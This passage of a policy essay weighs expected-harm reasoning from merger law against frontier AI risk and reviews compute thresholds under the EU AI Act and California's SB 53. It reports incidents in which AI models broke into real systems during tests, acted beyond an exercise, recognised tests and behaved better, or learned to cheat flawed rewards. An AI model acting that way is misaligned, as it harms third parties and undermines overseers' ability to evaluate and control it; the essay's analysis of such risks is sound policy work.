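The two sides often fail to answer each other because they don't separate two accusations. The first, that the companies chose the structure to avoid review, depends on what they intended. The second, that the deal harmed competition, depends on what the start-up would otherwise have done. Microsoft could have been trying to avoid review of a harmless deal, and Nvidia could have removed its best challenger even if it had an innocent reason for its structure. Emails about avoiding regulators would help to prove only the first accusation.

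Evidence about the start-up, before and after the deal, bears on the second.

| Evidence | Suggests a lost rival | Suggests ordinary hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Position before the deal | Growing, with investors willing to fund it | Losing users or unable to raise money |
| New products | It stops designing its own | It releases a new model or chip that customers choose over the buyer's |
| The non-exclusive licence | Nobody else takes one, or can use it without the engineers | The buyer's competitors take licences and sell products |
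| Customers | They leave because nobody can support the product | They stay, or were already leaving |
| The hired team's work | The buyer ends the project | The buyer sells a better version at a competitive price |

The first row matters most, because a start-up that was already failing would look worse a year later with or without the deal. Pi was barely growing before Inflection's deal with Microsoft. Inflection has since moved away from consumers and put limits on Pi, which makes it look like a lost rival, but most of that decline probably can't count against the deal.

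The Windsurf case is less worrying for competition in coding assistants. Google hired the research team, but Cognition bought the remaining business within weeks and could use it to compete.

Scale AI suffered the clearest damage, and one investor compared the company to a "gutted fish". It was a supplier rather than a rival to Meta, preparing training data for many AI developers. Google and others left because they saw it as part of a competitor. They lost an independent supplier, which is the kind of harm the FTC feared from Illumina. But they could leave quickly, which suggests that they had alternatives. If so, the deal hurt Scale AI much more than its customers.

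Groq is the most serious case, because a dominant company took most of the engineers from a credible challenger in a neighbouring market. The $650 million that Groq has been raising shows that some investors still see a business there, but not what kind of business it will be. If Groq uses the money to design a new generation of chips and wins customers from Nvidia, the deal will look much more like ordinary hiring. If it mainly rents out computers built on its existing chips, it may be profitable for years without putting much pressure on Nvidia.

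The Justice Department may not want to wait for the answer, and it can ask for some evidence now. Groq's plans for its next chip, its talks with investors in 2025 and any offers it turned down would show what the company expected to do without Nvidia. Officials could also ask whether other chip companies have sought a licence since, and on what terms Groq would grant one.

If the department proved harm, it could not order engineers to go back to Groq. It could ask a court to stop Nvidia from penalising those who leave, or to make Nvidia share improvements to the designs it licensed. Either remedy would help only if someone outside Nvidia still knew how to build the chips.

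## Does expected-harm reasoning work for catastrophic AI risk?

The Justice Department's Groq inquiry is about whether chip customers lost a competitor. An official might worry instead that an AI system will help someone start a pandemic, or escape its developer's control. Hemphill and Wu's rule for purchases weighs the probability of harm times its size against the benefits of the deal. The rule doesn't refer to competition, so in principle it could cover a pandemic too. But they didn't propose it for that purpose, and it needs another term before it fits.

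### A fourth term

When officials block a purchase, they prevent all the harm that the purchase would have done. A safety rule usually leaves most of the danger in place, because it covers some developers and not others, or catches some failures and misses the rest. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe, *r* the share of that risk the measure removes, *H* the harm, and *C* the cost of the measure, including any useful AI that people go without. The measure is worth taking when

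*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose that *H* is $100 trillion, somewhat less than a year of the world's economic output, *r* is 1 per cent and *C* is $10 billion. The measure's expected benefit is then *p* × $1 trillion, which equals its cost when *p* is 1 per cent. Someone who puts *p* at 10 per cent expects a benefit of $100 billion and should support the measure, while someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent expects $1 billion and should oppose it.

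In the invented Deal A, officials could overestimate *p* by a factor of nearly four and still be right to block the purchase. Here a tenfold error in either direction from the break-even point changes whether the measure is justified, and *r* is no better known than *p*. The table gives the expected benefit of the $10 billion measure for different values of *p* and *r*.

| | *r* = 0.1% | *r* = 1% | *r* = 10% |
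|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.1% | $0.1bn | $1bn | $10bn |
| *p* = 1% | $1bn | $10bn | $100bn |
| *p* = 10% | $10bn | $100bn | $1,000bn |

Arguments about AI risk are mostly about *p*, but *r* matters exactly as much, and it can be negative. If a rule moves the most advanced work to a less careful developer, it adds to the danger, and a larger *H* makes the rule worse.

The terms in an expected-harm calculation also have to describe the same event over the same period. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe spread evenly over fifty years is about 0.2 per cent a year. If the catastrophe would cause $100 trillion of harm, a rule that costs $10 billion a year and removes 1 per cent of each year's risk would prevent only about $2 billion of expected harm a year. A single $10 billion payment that removed 1 per cent of the risk for all fifty years would prevent about $100 billion of expected harm, so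 it would easily be justified.

### Harm without a limit

$100 trillion is far too low a figure for the end of humanity. At $10 million per life, roughly the value American regulators use, eight billion lives are worth $80,000 trillion, which lowers the break-even *p* to one in 80,000. Some people would say that no finite sum is enough.

If *H* is infinite, any chance above zero, even one in a trillion, justifies any measure that removes some of the risk and has finite downsides. The formula cannot rank measures, because removing half the risk and removing a millionth of it both have infinite expected benefit. A ban on AI might also prevent the development of a vaccine that would have averted some other extinction. Both sides of the inequality would then be infinite, and the formula would give no answer.

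The economist Kim Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, traces such infinities to "protected values", things people refuse to trade for any amount of anything else. He keeps all losses finite, since ordinary decision theory assumes that people will accept a small enough chance of the worst outcome in return for some gain. He finds the refusal to trade on both sides of the argument. The strictest form of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until science shows that the damage will not occur, a higher standard of proof than a criminal court uses. The opposite position lets innovation proceed whatever the speculative danger.

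Jacobson and Mufarrige's exception for harms that nobody could risk has a milder version of this fault, because it doesn't specify how small a probability is too small to count. That hardly matters in merger cases, where the exception would rarely apply. But the exception would come up all the time with frontier AI, because people can imagine a catastrophe involving almost any very capable model.

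### Acting on rough estimates

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, argues that policymakers can act without precise numbers. He imagines an agency whose scientists report that a new technology could do enormous harm but cannot say how likely that is, and he thinks the agency should not have to wait for a better estimate. He was answering the computer scientists behind *AI Snake Oil*, who had argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. According to Tokson, a majority of AI experts in a recent survey gave at least a 10 per cent probability to human extinction or its equivalent from advanced AI. He accepts that this is a best guess and that regulation might still not be worthwhile. But governments already act on rough estimates when they deal with climate change, pandemics and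 genetic modification.

To show that the experts' guesses have some basis, Tokson divides the risk into three steps that forecasters can judge from precedents. The first is that AI becomes generally more capable than people, as it already is in some fields, such as chess. The second is that its goals diverge from ours. Some systems have already misbehaved, including one that learned to "sort" data by deleting it. The third is that people then die out. The precedent is what humans have done to less capable species, whose extinction rate has risen to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. Multiplying the probabilities of the three steps gives the overall probability.

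Suppose the three estimates are 50, 20 and 10 per cent, each assuming that the previous step has happened. Their product is 1 per cent, the break-even point in the example above. If each true figure could be half or double its estimate, the product could be anywhere from 0.125 to 8 per cent. Dividing the question into steps lets people argue about each one separately, but it doesn't clearly establish whether the risk is above or below the break-even point. The precedents also vary in quality. Misbehaving software is fairly similar to what people fear from later AI systems, but the dodo is a much weaker comparison.

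Tokson also recommends "maximin", the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule needs no probabilities, but applying it strictly here leads to the awkward conclusion that officials should reject the measure. The measure removes only 1 per cent of the risk, so a catastrophe could still happen with it in place. The worst outcome without the measure is a loss of $100 trillion, and the worst with it is the same loss plus the $10 billion spent. Maximin favours regulation only when the regulation rules out the catastrophe or makes it less severe.

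A rule closer to what Tokson seems to want would use the most pessimistic estimate of *p* that serious experts hold. If that estimate is 10 per cent, the measure passes easily. But the result then depends on which experts count as serious, and a consistent pessimist would also have to use the highest estimate of *C*.

### When nobody can list the outcomes

Tokson's steps all lead to the same outcome, but AI might cause disasters that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the central problem. Doctors may worry that a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like and how harmful it is, so they only have to find out how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI, the list of things that could go wrong is incomplete, which makes this a case of deep uncertainty. Officials reviewing a merger are closer to the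 doctors' position, since they know to look for higher prices, worse products or slower innovation.

Carpenter and colleagues also warn against assuming that the worst event so far is the worst possible. They propose to extend the list by having one group write detailed accounts of catastrophes that have not happened. A separate group, experienced in insurance underwriting, would then estimate how often each would happen and how much damage it would do. An agency would publish each account with its estimates, then commission another.

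The US government already does part of this for terrorism insurance. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. They didn't have to estimate how likely the attack was, so the exercise supports the method for the harm, *H*, but doesn't test it for the probability, *p*, which is harder to estimate.

The total is easy to calculate once the estimates exist. Suppose the writers produce ten scenarios, and the underwriters think each has a one in 1,000 chance of happening in a year and would cost $500 billion. Each adds $500 million to the expected annual loss, for a total of $5 billion. An analyst who had thought of only two of these scenarios would count $1 billion.

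The calculation doesn't show that the underwriters are right. Carpenter and colleagues measure the other analyst's error against the underwriters' own total, so an analyst who imagines fewer scenarios will always seem to underestimate the harm. Each new scenario, however far-fetched, raises the total unless the underwriters give it a probability of zero. AI will therefore look more dangerous the longer the writers work. Separating the writers from the underwriters is a partial safeguard, because underwriters find it easier to call a scenario absurd if they didn't invent it. But if the underwriters are anxious too, the process could push an estimate past the level at which a regulator would ban something.

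Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Real disasters may trigger one another, as when a power failure disrupts banks. Attackers could learn from published scenarios, and a misaligned AI system might deliberately choose an action that no one had written about. Keeping some scenarios private would help, but fewer people could check them. Carpenter and colleagues also reject assigning an infinite or massive loss to one imagined disaster, which would let it outweigh all of AI's possible benefits.

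The scenarios may help more with *r* than with *p*. A useful scenario includes a step where someone could have prevented the disaster, such as a laboratory noticing a suspicious order. Officials can find out what it would cost to be ready at that step, even if the underwriters' probabilities are poor.

### The cost of each kind of mistake

Antitrust lawyers have argued for decades about whether false positives or false negatives do more harm. Kaivanto uses the harms from these two errors to reconcile the precautionary principle with an "innovation principle" that European industry has promoted since 2013. The weak form of the precautionary principle, from the Rio Declaration of 1992, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Under the weak form of the innovation principle, officials should take full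 account of how a rule would affect innovation. Kaivanto argues that the two are compatible, because each draws officials' attention to a harm that supporters of the other tend to leave out.

His method compares the expected costs of the two mistakes:

*K* = [(1 − *p*) × cost of a false positive] ÷ [*p* × cost of a false negative].

Officials should intervene when their evidence is more than *K* times as likely if the technology is harmful as if it is harmless. In the running example, a false positive wastes $10 billion. A false negative allows $1 trillion of harm but saves the $10 billion, a net cost of $990 billion. When *p* is 1 per cent, *K* is (0.99 × 10) ÷ (0.01 × 990), or exactly 1, so Kaivanto's method and the four-term formula have the same break-even point.

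When *p* is 0.1 per cent, *K* is about 10, so officials should intervene only when they see evidence that is about ten times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. When *p* is 10 per cent, *K* is about 0.09, so they should intervene unless the evidence is about eleven times as likely if AI is safe as if it is dangerous.

Kaivanto describes the possible decisions as traffic lights. The light is red if *K* is so small that hardly any result from the available tests could reassure officials, and green if *K* is so large that hardly any result could alarm them. It is amber for values in between, which means officials should wait and monitor.

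Better tests widen the amber range. Suppose that *p* is 10 per cent and that a test gives harmful and harmless systems overlapping scores, with averages one standard deviation apart. A harmless system would score well enough to avoid intervention about 3 times in 100. If the averages are only half a standard deviation apart, it would do so about 3 times in a million, so the test is hardly worth running. Poor science can therefore be a reason to decide now, based on the costs of intervening and of not intervening. Kaivanto thinks this helps explain why the public debate is so polarised. People who don't trust the tests at all have no reason to wait for results, so some want AI stopped and others want every restriction lifted.

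Regulators can stay in the amber range by using a "regulatory sandbox", which allows a new product only for a limited time and among a limited number of users. This works for a medical device because the regulator can estimate the consequences of its mistakes. Kaivanto doesn't think it works for general-purpose AI models, because their uses are so open-ended that nobody can identify those consequences. His reason is close to Carpenter's objection, and it limits how far the traffic lights apply to frontier AI. Kaivanto's insistence that officials specify a measure before asking whether precaution is justified does carry over, since each measure has its own downsides.

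### Precaution in competition law

Portuese uses "precautionary antitrust" as a criticism. Lianos, in *Synthetic futures and competition law*, argues that competition authorities already take a precautionary approach to AI and should do so more deliberately. He finds precaution in the old American aim of stopping monopolies in their incipiency, in the protection of potential competitors, and in any weighing of errors that gives more weight to false negatives than to false positives.

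Lianos argues that officials' response should depend on what they know. If they know the possible outcomes and the probabilities, they can decide case by case. If they know the possible outcomes but not the probabilities, they should identify the types of case that tend to cause serious harm, reverse the burden of proof for those, and adjust their remedies as they learn. If they know neither, and the harm would be very hard to contain, they may go as far as prohibition.

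The strongest response therefore comes when the least is known, which is hard to justify on Kaivanto's reasoning. Intervening without evidence makes sense only if the expected harm from wrongly holding back is much greater than the expected harm from wrongly intervening. Ignorance is no reason to think so, because people who cannot list the harms of a general-purpose technology usually cannot list its benefits either.

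Lianos writes about harm to competition and expressly sets existential threats aside, though he remarks that they may also call for precaution. His article is good evidence that competition law already acts on serious but unproven threats, but it leaves open whether the same approach suits catastrophic risks.

### What developers reveal

When a start-up has no revenue, officials look at what the buyer paid and what its executives wrote. AI developers also know more about their products than outsiders do, and some publish part of what they know. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the expected harm from the known misalignment of the company's models is low. It assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately and lists weaknesses in its case, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

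These assessments mostly use words instead of numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from misaligned autonomous actions "very low, but not fully negligible". The 2026 verdict on misalignment was "low". The change shows that the company has become more worried, but readers can't tell whether "low" means one in thirty or one in three thousand, and those figures lead to opposite decisions in the running example.

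A report that a company writes for publication is more like the submission that merging companies send to a regulator than like an internal document such as the Visa executive's drawing of a volcano. Its reassurances therefore deserve less weight than its admissions, which are embarrassing to make. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz picks out several admissions, including one that unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring.

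Incidents are harder to dismiss. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) discusses another incident, involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, along with patterns across the industry. Painter is president of METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities.

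A company's count of its own incidents is probably a minimum. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. The fourth turned up later, in transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then searched a broader set of about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

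A developer's spending on safety is the closest equivalent to the price a buyer pays in a merger. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the recent incidents. This is better evidence than a merger price in one respect. In Gilbert and Melamed's algebra, *p* drops out because a firm that is less likely to become a rival also costs less to buy. A developer loses as much from delaying training whether or not the danger is real, so accepting the delay suggests the developer takes *p* seriously. But the developer may also be protecting its reputation or trying to avoid regulation, and outsiders cannot separate these motives.

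### Low, but not ruled out

In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July. They attributed this mostly to the limits of the models' capabilities and much less to safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but removed nothing.

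Reviewers can reasonably agree that a risk is low while doubting the evidence for it. Suppose, as an invented example, that they are 95 per cent sure a developer's assessment is sound. If it is, *p* is 0.01 per cent, and if it is wrong, *p* is 10 per cent. The overall probability is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 10, or about 0.5 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the assessment is wrong. The $10 billion measure fails the expected-harm test at that probability. If the reviewers were only 90 per cent sure, the overall probability would be just over 1 per cent and the measure would barely pass. More reassuring results within the developer's assessment would hardly affect the decision, but a better check of whether the assessment is sound could settle it.

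A risk that is low because the models cannot yet do much harm will not stay low as they improve, so it has to be reassessed with each generation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in November about AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

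Outsiders also have trouble checking METR's work. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers much more access, then redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Merging companies also have secrets, but a judge can read them in a lawsuit.

### No past cases

The drug researchers could estimate how often buyers close competing projects because thousands of purchases had already happened. No AI catastrophe has happened, and the four years since ChatGPT's release are only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk were the same every year, four years without a catastrophe would be consistent with an annual risk as high as 53 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. It would take nearly 300 such years to bring that upper limit down to 1 per cent.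 The risk probably varies from year to year anyway, since the models keep changing.

Competition officials can often learn from small harms before a large one occurs. Lianos describes how they did so with pricing algorithms, which might learn to keep prices high without any agreement between people. In the mid-2010s the evidence was mostly theoretical. Computer experiments then found that simple learning programs could settle on high prices without communicating, and a study of German petrol stations gave similar evidence. In August 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents. If the allegations are right, tenants paid too much while the evidence accumulated, but a court can award them damages.

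### Harms that cannot be undone

Easterbrook's case for restraint relied on markets repairing themselves. Even a badly damaged market can recover, though perhaps slowly, but deaths from a pandemic are permanent. Lianos distinguishes strong irreversibility, where the costs of going back are insurmountable, from weak irreversibility, where they are modest. AI risks include both. Engineers can restart a power grid that an AI system has shut down, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copied it.

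Irreversible harm changes the value of waiting, a point Kaivanto takes from work by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher on building in wilderness. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and a test will reveal which in a year. Taking the $10 billion measure now brings an average benefit of $50.5 billion, or $40.5 billion after its cost. Officials who wait can skip the measure if the danger turns out to be small, so waiting is worth $45 billion on average if nothing goes wrong in the meantime. If 9 per cent of the danger falls within that year, waiting loses its advantage. Waiting makes sense only when a good test is close and the coming year is relatively safe.

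Intervention can do damage as permanent as the harm in *H*. If delaying AI postpones a cancer treatment, some patients will die before it arrives, and those deaths belong in *C*.

### One deal and a whole technology

Blocking a merger stops one buyer from owning one company, and someone else can still develop the product. A rule for frontier AI may affect everyone who uses the models, so *C* can be enormous. Blocking a merger also removes the harm from that merger, but a rule that makes one developer wait may achieve much less, because its competitors can still build the same thing.

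Both problems depend on the measure. The table uses the same $100 trillion harm and three invented measures.

| Measure | *C* | *r* | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests before release | $1bn | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Six-month delay for the largest models | $200bn | 2% | 10% |
| Ten-year worldwide halt | $20,000bn | 50% | 40% |

Someone who thinks *p* is 1 per cent should support the tests and oppose the other two, and isn't being inconsistent. The figures for the halt are especially doubtful because they assume every country would obey it.

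The strongest reason to act earlier on AI than on a merger is that the harm could be permanent. Another is that models improve quickly, and METR's reassurance depended mainly on what the models could not yet do. The best reasons for waiting are that nobody has a good estimate of *r* for most measures and that a broad restriction could cost more than any blocked merger. These are strong reasons against the delay and the halt, but weak ones against cheap tests, which officials can drop if they prove useless and which produce some of the missing evidence.

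### Evidence that would narrow *p* and *r*

Cotra argues that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could prove false. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to pass it.

Developers could make claims specific enough for a test to disprove. A company might say in advance that its model will exceed its instructions in at most one in 100 runs of an outside test. Nine violations in 43 runs would refute that claim, while about 300 runs without a violation would support it at the 95 per cent level. Showing that a catastrophe has at most a one in 100 chance per year would likewise take about 300 years without one, but testers can finish 300 runs in days. The result would apply only to situations like the test, and a model that recognises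 the test may behave better than usual.

Forecasters could be tested in a similar way. If they published predictions about next year's incidents, others could check them and give more weight to the accurate forecasters' views on the larger risk. Someone who predicts incidents well may still be wrong about extinction, but at present nobody can tell whether a confident forecaster is also accurate.

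Testers could estimate *r* by repeating the same exercise with a safeguard on and off. The British runs had the usual safeguards off. If turning them on cut the bad runs from nine to three, the safeguards would have stopped two-thirds of such incidents. They might stop a much smaller share of catastrophes, because a model capable of causing one may also be better at evading the safeguards. Testers can allow for this by instructing the model to evade them and counting how often it succeeds.

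## Using merger law's thresholds, presumptions and remedies on frontier AI

Better tests would show officials how a model behaves, but a law also has to settle which models they examine, who bears the burden of proof, whether developers must delay release until the review ends, and what happens if the results are bad. Merger law has rules on each of these questions, and the AI laws in Europe and California already contain rules similar to some of them.

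### Thresholds for deals and for models

No agency could review every merger, so companies in the United States report only deals above the notification threshold. A deal's price is a poor guide to whether the deal will do harm, but both companies know the price and it is hard to dispute. Lawmakers use training computation in the same way for AI. They count floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs, and a developer knows roughly how many it will need before training starts.

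The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a figure still in the law as of 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶, ten times as high.

| | US merger notification | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A deal worth more than $133.9m | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
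| Extra test of size | Company size, for mid-sized deals | None | Revenue above $500m, for the heaviest duties |
| What follows | Report the deal and wait, normally 30 days | Notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents | Publish safety information and report serious incidents |
| How the line moves | Each year, with the economy | The Commission must amend it when technical progress requires | The legislature would have to change it |

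The European rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews (*EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Three weeks later the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

Four months into enforcement, Anthropic's chief science officer cast doubt on the higher of the two thresholds. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, mainly discussed how developers might slow themselves down. According to a Chinese account of the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He credited better algorithms, and thought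 a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ in a single training run. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, points out that Kaplan said only "most", so the largest Claude models could have used more.

### Avoiding the line and outgrowing it

A model can fall below a threshold because its developer arranged it or because the threshold is out of date. Merger law is mainly equipped to handle deliberate avoidance, such as drug deals priced just under the reporting threshold or some licence-and-hire deals, because American officials can disregard an arrangement made to escape notification. An AI developer could similarly stop a training run at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations to stay under a threshold of 10²⁶, or train a large model that it never releases and use that model's answers to train a smaller one that stays under the threshold.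 Officials could address the second tactic by counting the computation used for both models.

Anthropic's reported training compute doesn't look like avoidance. Developers avoiding a threshold would tend to stop just below it, as the drug buyers did, but Anthropic reported that many of its models used considerably less than 10²⁶. The company has also asked since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believes it trains more efficiently. This is decent evidence, though all of it comes from the company, and most developers keep their figures secret. If Anthropic's account is accurate, an anti-avoidance rule would be useless here because officials would find no improper purpose.

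Merger thresholds and computation thresholds go out of date in opposite directions. Inflation raises deal prices, so a fixed merger threshold would catch smaller and smaller deals, and officials raise it each year to keep pace. Better algorithms lower the computation needed for a given ability, so a fixed computation threshold lets through increasingly capable models. If the computation needed fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that first took 10²⁶ operations would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would offset only about two years of this decline.

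How far the threshold should fall depends on its purpose. Officials who want to see only the few most capable models can adjust it to whatever the leading developers are using. If they want to see every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, they have to keep lowering it as algorithms improve, and the rule will cover more developers, including smaller ones, every year.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, raised this problem on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he warned that a 10²⁵ cutoff could burden smaller developers and help better-funded ones, and noted that it was about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models. Anthropic's disclosure four days later makes the comparison with 10²⁷ much weaker. His point about cost is a good objection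 to a plain 10²⁵ rule, but a weaker one to a rule limited to large developers, which is what Anthropic proposed. A size limit, however, could miss a laboratory that has a dangerous model but no revenue, just as Instagram had none.

### Measuring ability instead of computation

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers set themselves common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training (lower is better). Pachocki likes this measure because it summarises a broad range of abilities in one number and is available early. Kaplan's main objection is that it misses the effects of the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. 机器之心 gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on an index that combines many tests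 of ability.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also asks how much a developer would have to sacrifice to manipulate each measure. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a developer could make that figure look worse while sacrificing almost nothing, for instance by changing how it ends pretraining. To make a finished model score worse on tests of ability, it would have to sell a worse product or lie. Merger officials could use the same reasoning, since a buyer sacrifices little by lowering the price a few million dollars and much more by giving up control of what it is buying.

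A badly chosen limit can also push developers towards more dangerous training methods. Kaplan thinks a cap on pretraining would lead them to train smaller models with more intense reinforcement learning, where one flawed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated audits, scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest of four recent models to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most aware that it was being tested. Merger review may have had a similar effect, as FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson believes that strict review of purchases encouraged licence-and-hire deals.

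Notification thresholds are still worth copying because they give officials a list of where to look with little effort. An AI threshold needs regular reviews that can lower it, and a second trigger based on tests of what the finished model can do. Of the two laws, the European one is better suited to this because it lets the Commission change the threshold and act on models below it.

### Presuming that a model is risky

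The EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its training passes 10²⁵ operations, and classes it as posing systemic risk, so the Commission does not have to show that the model is dangerous. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text, explains that the Act requires such early notice because developers reserve their computers well before training begins. The Commission may therefore hear about a model before it exists, whereas merging companies normally file after they have agreed on a deal.

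The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument insufficiently substantiated, the model keeps its systemic-risk classification.

Companies can also rebut an American merger presumption, but once they have answered the figures on concentration, the government must still persuade the judge on all the evidence. If that evidence is evenly balanced, the government loses. Under the AI Act, the final burden is on the provider, so the provider loses its argument with the Commission when the evidence is balanced. The Commission also has an easier task under the Act than in its own merger cases, which start without a presumption.

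| | Who establishes the triggering fact | What the company can show in reply | Who loses if the evidence is even | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US merger presumption | The government, from market shares | That the deal is unlikely to harm competition | The government | A court can block the deal |
| AI Act, above 10²⁵ | The provider, from its own records | That this model is an exception | The provider | Duties to test, reduce risks and report |
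| AI Act, designation | The Commission, from a list of criteria | New reasons, at least six months later | Unclear, since Article 52 sets no standard | The same duties |

The last column gives the reason for the heavier burden on AI developers. A mistaken merger presumption can stop a useful deal, while a mistaken AI presumption makes a company run tests it didn't need. In the invented comparison of safety measures, outside tests were worthwhile at a much smaller chance of catastrophe than a six-month delay was. A presumption that leads only to testing can therefore rest on fairly weak evidence, but officials should not use it to keep a model off the market.

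The evidence behind the AI presumption is weaker than in merger law, where economists have studied for decades how concentration affects prices. The AI presumption assumes both that computation predicts a model's ability and that ability predicts harm. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, argue that computation and model size attract regulators because they are easy to define and measure, but that they are often poor proxies for the many harms that different uses can cause. A model that writes children's stories and one that drafts legal documents raise different concerns even if they took the same computation to train.

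They would regulate uses and effects, and keep technical proxies to a minimum. This works well for biased hiring decisions or invented legal citations, where a regulator of employers or lawyers can step in. It works less well for a model that can plan an attack on a power grid, because a user who wants to do that isn't in a regulated profession. For such harms a rough technical proxy is useful, and merger law's presumption can be used with little change, as long as it only opens an inquiry.

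### Models below the threshold

A computation threshold will miss an unusually efficient model, much as market shares missed Instagram, so the AI Act has an equivalent of merger law's call-in power. The European Commission may designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The criteria, listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the size or quality of the training data and the amount of computation. For models that underlie AI agents, the Commission says that autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive, though it calls its thinking preliminary. California's SB 53 has no such power for efficient models that fall below its threshold.

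The Commission has a stronger legal basis here than it had for referrals in the Illumina case, because the Act expressly grants the designation power.

Regulators will have difficulty finding models below the threshold. Companies usually announce their deals, and competitors complain about the ones they dislike, but a developer below the threshold doesn't have to report and may be training in secret. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face on their own. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. McCandlish says the incident fell outside the American rules because they relied on the 10²⁶ threshold alone.

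The AI Office now has a complaints form for the public, a channel for companies that build on other developers' models, and a confidential channel for whistle-blowers. Call-in powers would work well for frontier AI in theory, but their value will depend on whether people use channels like these. Insiders matter more for frontier AI than in merger control, because competitors can read about a rival's acquisition in the news but can't see a rival's unreleased model.

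### Waiting for permission

Companies that report a merger may not close it until the review is over. In the United States, they may go ahead if the agencies do nothing before the waiting period ends. The European Commission must issue a decision, but if it misses its deadline, the law treats the merger as approved. By contrast, a new drug stays off the market until a regulator approves it.

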